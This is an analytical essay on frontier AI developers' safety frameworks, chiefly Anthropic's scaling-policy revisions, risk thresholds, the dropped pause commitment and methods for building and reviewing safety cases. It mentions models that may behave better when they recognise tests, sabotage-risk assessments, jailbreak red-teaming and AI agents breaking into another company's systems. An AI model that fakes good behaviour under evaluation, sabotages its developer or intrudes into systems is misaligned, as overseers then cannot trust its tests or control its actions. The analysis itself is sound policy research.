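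The July change shows how much such details can matter. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and that the tools restore the old pace. AI has then doubled the speed of research relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants to detect the point at which improvements in AI begin to speed up further improvements, and steady progress is poor evidence of that. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

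By November this was in dispute. thezvi reports that METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for an internal model that thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2, so thezvi argues that Anthropic had no basis for confidently placing Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. Anthropic could answer that its July wording refers to doubling the overall pace of progress, which is different from making research 1.9 times as fast as it would have been without AI. But thezvi's complaint is about Anthropic's confidence, and that complaint is strong. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, while under the current policy Anthropic considers this threshold met if it "determines" that the conditions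 hold, so it can now carry on when it is in doubt.

### What "cannot rule out" does

If doubt counts as a crossing, a developer has to argue that a model is below the threshold instead of only measuring whether it is above. Anthropic made this change in October 2024. Until then, it had specified its tests in advance and tried to keep a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. It replaced this approach with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and the best tests kept changing.

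The rule lets fewer dangerous models through, at the price of needless safeguards on some harmless ones. Let p be the chance that a model is above the threshold, H the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if:

p × H > C

If H is 50 times C, a 2% chance is enough to justify acting, so it makes sense to act on suspicion when the possible harm is very large. But nobody can rule anything out completely, so a developer has to decide how small p must be. Neither company attached a probability to the phrase when it announced these ratings.

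Safeguards can also block legitimate work, and developers have often had to loosen them. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms, though it still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, OpenAI admitted that its limits on Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

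The rule also stops distinguishing between models once all of them pass the easy tests. OpenAI has treated the whole GPT-5 series as High in biology, and Anthropic can no longer argue that any of its new models is low-risk. The threshold then works much like a compute trigger, and safety depends mostly on whether the safeguards are good enough and the next threshold is well placed.

Developers have applied the rule less consistently at that next threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. Anthropic was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, but treated the model as below that threshold. A strict "cannot rule out" rule might have required Anthropic to treat it as above the threshold.

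### The incentive not to declare a crossing

A developer that declares a threshold crossed takes on expensive duties, which under Anthropic's 2025 policy could have included a pause in training. It therefore has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive, put off a difficult study or adjust the wording. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who want to release a product tend to find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

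Both companies did activate safeguards before they had proof that a model had crossed a threshold, but in the early cases those safeguards were mostly ready. Anthropic had been preparing ASL-3 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later described its cost as reasonable. OpenAI had set out its preparations for High biological capability a month before it released ChatGPT agent. These decisions show that companies will treat a threshold as crossed when doing so requires little of them. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI took the precaution it already had safeguards for, and declined the one for which its internal monitoring would have been inadequate.

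Astra is better evidence for the reply, since OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and restricted abilities that customers wanted. But OpenAI had special reasons to be careful. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and politicians and journalists were watching. A Critical rating is also good advertising to anyone who wants to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first at the Critical level. A high rating for helping novices make weapons would be worse advertising, since few customers would pay more for that ability.

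Anthropic is probably more tempted to avoid admitting a crossing in AI research than in biology. For a model above CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Its public models already have expanded biological safeguards, so admitting a crossing might change little. If it admitted that a model had crossed the research threshold, it would need an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and it might have to delay development if it were clearly ahead of its competitors. Anthropic also reworded the research threshold twice in four months. It may have done so to avoid a crossing, but its own explanation, that the threshold is hard to define, fits equally well.

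We can't tell how strong the incentive is by counting the precautionary activations, because a developer that wrongly placed a model just below a threshold would publish much the same documents as one that placed it correctly. Outside testers who lose nothing if a model crosses a threshold are a better check. In September, Anthropic reported that METR's findings on AI research agreed with its own. Two months later, according to thezvi, METR's central estimate was close to a doubling and its upper estimate was well above that, but Anthropic still got to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

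## Specifying safeguards before the model exists

Even when testers classify a model correctly, a fixed standard protects people only if its writers chose the right safeguards in advance. Anthropic wrote such a standard in 2023, applied it to a model in 2025 and stopped writing new ones in 2026. Its reasons for loosening its requirements in stages over those years are good evidence of what a company can usefully decide before a model exists.

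### From a list of controls to an argument

| Version | Date | Change to what Anthropic fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Detailed safeguards for ASL-3, with ASL-4 and above largely undefined |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Overall standards and criteria in place of the detailed safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 security |
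| 3.0 | February 2026 | No fixed controls for future levels and no general promise to pause |

In version 2.0, Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt them as it learned more. Specific controls remained in a non-binding plan published at the same time. The plan included planting fake model weights to catch intruders, searching Anthropic's offices for listening devices and buying employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers. Anthropic could drop any of these without breaking its policy, as long as it still met the overall standard.

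Anthropic left the higher levels mostly blank. It says it did so intentionally, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do. It had promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. When it put Opus 4 under ASL-3 two months later, it still had no ASL-4 standard.

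Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stopped trying to list safeguards for future risk levels in advance. Anthropic says that "providing a specific list of controls is overly rigid" and prefers to describe what sort of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover. It still uses the name ASL-3 for protections it already has, and promises to keep them at least as strong as they are now.

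### The insider exclusion

The biggest change to the security standard came in a footnote. Until May 2025 the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a "minor revision", excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4.

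Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two kinds of danger that called for ASL-3 security. For weapons, it thought a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give many people an unguarded model. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from the inside, which doesn't require a theft.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for sabotage but weaker for weapons. If an employee put stolen weights online, anyone with suitable computers could run a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could never patch it. One theft could therefore do more harm than many jailbreaks. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right if such a theft is very unlikely, but the company published no estimate of the probability.

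Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic. Karnofsky says that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some believed it should stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others believed that such employees were out of scope. He thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without its limit on outgoing data.

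The old footnote supported the stricter view, since it excluded only a small group of insiders. The amendment therefore replaced a standard that Anthropic would have struggled to meet with one it could meet fairly easily, a week before it had to comply. That looks bad, but it could be innocent. Preparing to activate the standard forced Anthropic to decide exactly what it covered, so Anthropic might have noticed the problem then even if it didn't want to weaken the standard. It could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing an assessment of its security against both the old and new wording.

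### What a fixed target achieved

Anthropic hoped its policy would be a "forcing function", a requirement that makes people do important work they might otherwise put off. In February 2026 it concluded that this had worked for ASL-3, because the policy had led it to develop better classifiers and the standard as a whole was feasible at a reasonable cost.

Karnofsky agrees, and explains why a public goal helped. Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose innocent questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners that offered Claude on their own platforms to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. They had a reason to cooperate because Anthropic had publicly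 committed to strong protection against jailbreaks and one officer was responsible for it. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic would have achieved as much protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

This evidence is limited because both accounts come from inside the company, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Other developers have since built classifiers against biological weapons too. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have had their own reasons that would have led Anthropic to build its classifiers even without the policy.

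The classifiers are also better evidence for fixing a target than a list of controls. When Anthropic activated them, its binding standards required neither classifiers nor a limit on outgoing data, and its engineers chose how to meet the targets. So the policy still seems to have driven investment after Anthropic gave up detailed lists in 2024. In 2026, however, Anthropic also gave up most of the binding targets for future levels, and the success of ASL-3 is a reason to regret that.

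Advance requirements can also limit self-serving reasoning. Suppose a company has finished an expensive model, a rival plans to release a similar one next week, and testers have just broken the safeguards in 30 hours. If the company decides only then whether 30 hours is enough, almost everyone involved has a reason to say yes. If it had decided a year earlier that safeguards must hold for 50 hours, it could still release the model, but somebody would have to propose lowering the requirement. People who set the requirement a year ahead also have less reason to favour a particular number, because they don't yet know which product it will delay.

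Finally, precise requirements make lapses easier to find. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under version 1.0, it found that it had:

- finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline;
- replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first;
- left basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step, out of some tests;
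- failed to design the tests in one field to establish the safety margin the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The late tests and the replaced ones look harmless. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test without them can make a model look less dangerous than it is. But Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely.

Version 2.0 relaxed several of these requirements. For example, testers had to match the efforts of realistic attackers rather than meet a prescribed level of effort. That wording makes it harder to call an omission a breach, because somebody first has to decide what a realistic attacker would do.

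### Where early requirements went wrong

Anthropic found that the three-month deadline, which was meant to catch dangerous models sooner, made teams put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. This may have made the tests worse at catching dangerous models.

The first policy also set a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. A model that reached it would have needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had decided that the abilities it had described did not justify ASL-3, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them. If a government had written the 2023 version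 into law, developers might have had to install expensive protections that Anthropic no longer thought necessary.

Listing protections against abilities that nobody has seen yet is even harder. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. A list written with only chat programs in mind might have included excellent filters for questions and answers, but little to protect against a model that acts on its own.

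A requirement can also draw effort away from work that would reduce risk more. Karnofsky thinks the security standard helped by leading Anthropic to build up its security staff and skills faster, but that it also concentrated attention on preventing theft of the weights and on a few measures such as the limit on outgoing data. He thinks the limit was a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. He also fears that people who have to carry out a rule they find unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

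This criticism applies to the target as much as to any list. Anthropic's engineers were free to choose their methods, but to meet the standard they had to protect the weights, so they had less reason to work on other security problems. A better target might have avoided this, but writing one would have required knowing in advance which kinds of attack would matter most.

### Levels that no company can reach alone

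Some requirements may be correct but impossible for any one company to meet alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined security levels for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyberattackers, such as the best state hacking agencies. Anthropic quotes RAND's conclusion that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

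But that quotation doesn't show that Anthropic's next level was out of reach. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, the level below SL5, which is meant to protect the weights from state-level adversaries. Karnofsky thinks this kind of security was out of reach as well. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within about two years. He sees no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

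Anthropic could perhaps have met the standard by slowing down, which it was supposed to do under the old policy if its protections were not ready. The case for dropping the requirement therefore depends on whether it would have been a good idea for Anthropic to slow down alone, as well as on what security engineers can do.

Karnofsky adds that such distant goals did not motivate people. Staff worked urgently towards ASL-3 because they could see how to finish it. For ASL-4, they could bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals.

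Version 3.0 puts this into practice with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching or beating, by January 2027, all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October with an automated system that it had compared with bounties run between April and September.

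This result shows that a company can meet a demanding goal without a threat to stop training. But some other goals were much easier. One was to launch research projects on unusually strong security, and Anthropic had launched them by 2 April. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. A company that chooses goals because they are achievable will probably meet many of them, but that doesn't show that its safeguards are strong enough for its models.

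### When it pays to decide early

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar, analysed the general choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A law can forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour or driving at an unreasonable speed. Kaplow calls the speed limit a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what people may do, and the ban on unreasonable speed a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as unreasonable.

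A rule takes more work to write than a standard because lawmakers have to study the problem first, but a standard is harder to use because drivers have to guess what a court will think and the court has to work out an answer in each case. Rules therefore tend to save work overall when similar cases come up often, while standards suit cases that are rare or differ widely.

A small formula, which simplifies Kaplow's argument and adds the risk that a list goes out of date, shows how this applies to AI safeguards. Let W be the work of writing a list in advance, s the work it saves for each model, n the number of models that will use it, and d the chance that it is useless by the time the first model needs it. Writing the list early saves work on average if:

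(1 − d) × n × s > W

Suppose the list takes 20 weeks of expert work and saves five weeks per model, unless it turns out to be useless. The expected savings exceed the 20 weeks after five models if the chance of that is 10%, but only after more than 20 models if the chance is 80%.

ASL-3 fits the first case fairly well. Anthropic wrote its final criteria about seven months before it needed them, understood jailbreaks and ordinary data theft reasonably well, and has reused the protections for later models. ASL-4 was closer to the second case. Nobody knew what such models would be like, and Anthropic might have had to rewrite the standard before using it once. Karnofsky similarly thinks specific lists make sense where people understand the protections well, which he considers at least moderately true of ASL-3, and that people can say much less about higher levels.

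The formula counts only the work of deciding, and two other considerations favour deciding early. The first is that some protections take a long time to build. A company that decides it needs an isolated computer network only after its model is finished may have to delay the release by months or go without one. Early requirements are therefore more useful for security than for classifiers, which Anthropic could retrain in under an hour.

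It also matters who makes the later decision. A court that judges whether a driver was going too fast has no interest in the driver arriving on time, but under a company's own policy, the people who later decide what counts as adequate protection usually want to release the model. Waiting to decide is much safer if an independent body makes the decision, because it can use the new information and has no product to sell.

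### The promise to pause

The sharpest dispute over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was about what the company would do if its safeguards were not ready. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic dropped this wording in version 3.0.

The earlier policy was an example of an if-then commitment. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, had described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. One advantage is that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can agree now on what to do if it does. Karnofsky also suggested an escape clause, in case a developer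 without such a commitment was close to building more capable models.

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause, which later became wider. Williams and Freund report that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, which could easily happen in ordinary competition.

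Anthropic now argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in some circumstances. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic must then match them.

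These conditions will rarely hold. Amodei says that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will usually lack clear evidence of a large lead. It also cannot see most of what its competitors do to protect their models. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

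Oliver Habryka, who has long favoured slowing AI progress directly, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever pausing looks like a bad idea. thezvi similarly complains that version 3.0 ultimately relies on trusting Anthropic.

Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a central aim of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firmer promise than it had made, and he takes significant responsibility for the change. He thinks a company that paused while the evidence was unclear would look alarmist and help its rivals. He also thinks it was better to change the policy openly,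 before a threshold forced a decision, than to abandon it at the last moment.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more positively. They describe three options Anthropic would have had if its protections were not ready. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that it was adding little to the danger from other companies. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks. They prefer the third because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company will not follow. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

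Their argument about honesty is good if the promise had no effect on what Anthropic would do, but a promise can be useful even if the company would probably break it. Suppose Anthropic would pause in the face of a serious danger 10% of the time without a promise and 25% with one, because breaking it would be embarrassing. The promise would usually fail but would still prevent some disasters. However, each broken promise would make similar promises by other companies less credible. Whether the promise does more good than harm depends on how much embarrassment influences a company under heavy competitive pressure, and nobody has good evidence on that.

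### A bad list and a weak commitment

Much of the argument over version 3.0 conflates the complaint that the requirements Anthropic set in advance were wrong with the complaint that Anthropic could rewrite them whenever it liked. Karnofsky's examples mostly concern the requirements themselves, and some are convincing. Habryka objects to Anthropic's freedom to rewrite them, which would apply even if every requirement had been perfect.

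Whether a list of safeguards is good is a separate question from whether it is enforced. A government could strictly enforce a bad list, and developers would then waste effort on it and might neglect better protections. A company could also write an excellent list and drop it once it became inconvenient. Replacing lists with arguments helps with the first problem but not the second, because a company can lower its standard for a good argument as easily as it can delete an item from a list.

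Anthropic's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher shows why the second problem matters. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make its "affirmative case" about misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the commitment to make that case. This may have changed little in practice, since Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and had published a report for Opus 4.6. But it no longer had to argue that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

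A company could limit this problem without freezing its policy by letting stricter requirements apply at once and making looser ones wait six months. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. With a six-month wait, the insider exclusion could not have applied to Opus 4 at launch, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old wording, delay the model or openly admit an exception. But it would also have had to keep a real mistake, such as the three-month testing deadline, for another six months. Anthropic could still repeal the waiting period unless someone outside the company had the power to stop it.

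Laws such as SB 53 provide some outside enforcement, but they may not cover a company's most important safety policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from it. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real". A company can have sensible reasons to keep legal paperwork apart from its main safety plan, but the separation lets Anthropic revise its more ambitious promises without changing the document that California enforces.

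Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down without a rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, which is weak evidence that investors did not object to the delay.

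The six-week delay supports Karnofsky's view that a flexible policy leaves room for caution. But it is far shorter than the years he thought a pause for state-proof security might take, and Anthropic decides for itself when the delay has achieved enough. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice this in time.

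In the same essay, Amodei called for slowing AI by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry, which is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it dropped its own promise because competitors had not made one. A law could bind all the companies in its jurisdiction at once, but not those abroad. Its writers would still have to specify the required improvements before seeing the models, or give someone the power to judge afterwards whether the improvements were sufficient.

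## Making and judging an open-ended risk argument

Anthropic now recommends "a strong argument" instead of a list of safeguards for future models. Frontier developers would argue that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. The protection this gives depends on what the argument contains and who can reject it.

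### The parts of an argument

A risk argument begins with a top claim about one model in one setting, for example that a chatbot with certain safeguards adds less than a stated amount of risk. The developer splits this claim into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence.

The developer can argue either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards stop people from misusing it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the first an inability safety case and the second a control safety case. An inability case is usually simpler, because it needs no evidence about jailbreaks. But a developer can no longer make one once a model does well on the tests, as Anthropic's models had in biology by early 2026.

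*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example of the second kind. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

| Part of the argument | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | With its safeguards, the model adds no more than an amount of expected harm called T | All the claims below |
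| Threat model | The only serious danger of this type comes from novices who follow one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| Safeguards | Red-teamers are better at getting past the safeguards than novices would be | The red-teamers' skills, pay and access |
| Honest testing | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons to think it has neither the motive nor the skill to fake |
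| Treatment of doubt | Uncertain estimates err towards too much risk | Expert judgement |
| Response | The developer will correct a growing danger within a month | Written procedures |
| Upkeep | The safeguards will stay in place | Written procedures, and the lack of outsiders likely to remove them |
| Residual risk | The estimated risk is below T and will stay there for the next month | A calculation |

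In about half a dozen places in the full case, the only evidence is expert judgement. Even if the red team produced excellent data, the conclusion would still depend on what experts believe about novices and weapons.

### From jailbreaking time to a risk figure

The calculation starts with a set of harmful requests that experts write to cover the route to harm. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them while the developer times the attempts. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer). The results give a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they got answered in a given time.

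Banning red-teamers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the adjusted curves into an estimate, E(r), of the time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The next step is to work out how much this delay matters. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let p_pre be the chance of success with an unguarded model after a given time, and p_post the chance with a safeguarded one. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow the novice down:

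p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Experts also estimate how many novices try each year, how long they are willing to keep going, and how much damage a success would do. Multiplying the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage gives the yearly risk. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist with no AI model, and what remains is the risk the model adds. (The published equation for the risk with no AI model uses the unguarded model's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

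The numbers in this example are invented. Ten novices try each year, and each one who persists long enough has a 5% chance of success. With an unguarded model, the project takes 30 days and 60 requests. Red-teamers need a day to get each request past the safeguards, which adds 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 180 | 2% | 0.01 |
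| Unguarded model | 30 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Safeguarded model | 90 | 10% | 0.05 |

The unguarded model adds 0.24 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.04, so the safeguards remove five-sixths of the added risk.

If twice as many novices try, the added risk doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. If instead a jailbreak takes half a day rather than a day, and 25% of novices would persist for the 60 days they then need, the added risk nearly triples from 0.04 to 0.115. If the project still takes 30 days without safeguards but only five of the questions need a jailbreak, at a day each, the safeguards add only five days. If 45% of novices would persist for those 35 days, the added risk is 0.215, about 90% of what it would be with no safeguards.

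Clymer and colleagues do not say which of their assumptions matters most, but in this example it is that a novice needs many dangerous answers. If a novice needs only a few, safeguards that delay each answer achieve very little. The assumed number of attempts could be further from the truth, since nobody has good data on it, but a developer can allow for that by assuming a high number and building stronger safeguards.

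The plan for dealing with a leaked jailbreak relies on the same assumption. Clymer and colleagues simulate all the safeguards failing at once, using example values, and the risk takes three months to pass T because novices need time to use the answers. A developer that responds within one month would therefore be fast enough. But if a novice needed only five answers, they could collect them in an afternoon, and a later patch would not help. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply where a few requests can lead to serious harm.

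Anthropic's case for its ASL-3 safeguards relied on a similar assumption. More red-teaming cannot test it, because it is about how people make weapons.

### What counts as acceptable

Clymer and colleagues write the limit on acceptable risk as T and leave the developer to set it. If each success in the example killed 1,000 people, the safeguarded model would add 40 expected deaths a year. A company might accept that for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a regulator might not, even if they agreed on every fact.

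Anthropic's policy sets no such number. In each Risk Report, the company must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may also argue that its own models add relatively little to it, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. By that reasoning, Anthropic could find a model easier to justify as its competitors became more careless.

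It also matters who bears the burden of proof, because weak evidence counts against release if the developer must show that its model is safe, but in favour of release if a regulator must show that it is dangerous. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That would put the burden on developers. But the proposal left open how it would be enforced, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. A burden of proof has little effect unless someone can rule that a developer has not met it.

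### How confident to be in the argument

A claim that the risk is below T is of little use without some idea of how likely the claim is to be right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine this using an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They took a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part:

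0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

An argument that depends on seven independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has about a 70% chance of having no false claims. The misuse case above has ten claims at its lowest level, not counting one that is true by definition. If those ten were independent and each 95% likely to be true, the argument would have about a 40% chance of containing a false claim, though the model might still be safe.

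Like Ord and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues accept that independent lines of evidence can help. A developer can also make a weaker claim and be more confident in it. For example, it might be unable to defend the claim that a model creates no cyber risk, but have good evidence that the chance of an attack costing more than a certain amount is below 1%. Readers need to know both the claimed risk and the developer's confidence in that claim, because either figure can look reassuring by itself.

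Believable numbers for confidence are hard to find. Barrett and colleagues suggest having a panel of language models estimate the probabilities, which would let outsiders repeat the process. But a panel can give the same wrong answer every time, particularly if the models were trained on much the same text. Their proposal to have outsiders look for flaws seems more useful, since a developer is unlikely to notice what it has overlooked. They also point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards for aircraft software, which specify how much checking a given level of danger requires.

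### How Anthropic's arguments fared

Anthropic published its first argument of this kind in 2025, claiming that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR read the unredacted text and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which appeared that October, months after both models had gone on sale.

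Anthropic made the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) agreed again, but with more reservations. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

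Evidence from weeks of public use cannot help anyone decide whether to release a model, because it is available only after release. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the disaster that the report was supposed to rule out might have happened during those weeks.

The most critical review concerned the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

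- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have appeared to agree that the model fell short.
- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and METR thought that this could push people towards a safer-sounding answer.
- Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.
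- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the threshold out.

METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate research, but research could become dangerously fast before it was fully automated. For example, AI might do all the engineering and experiments while people still chose what to study.

METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen no other evidence. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. The report would therefore have passed if a reviewer had to decide only whether the model was safe, but not if Anthropic had to prove it.

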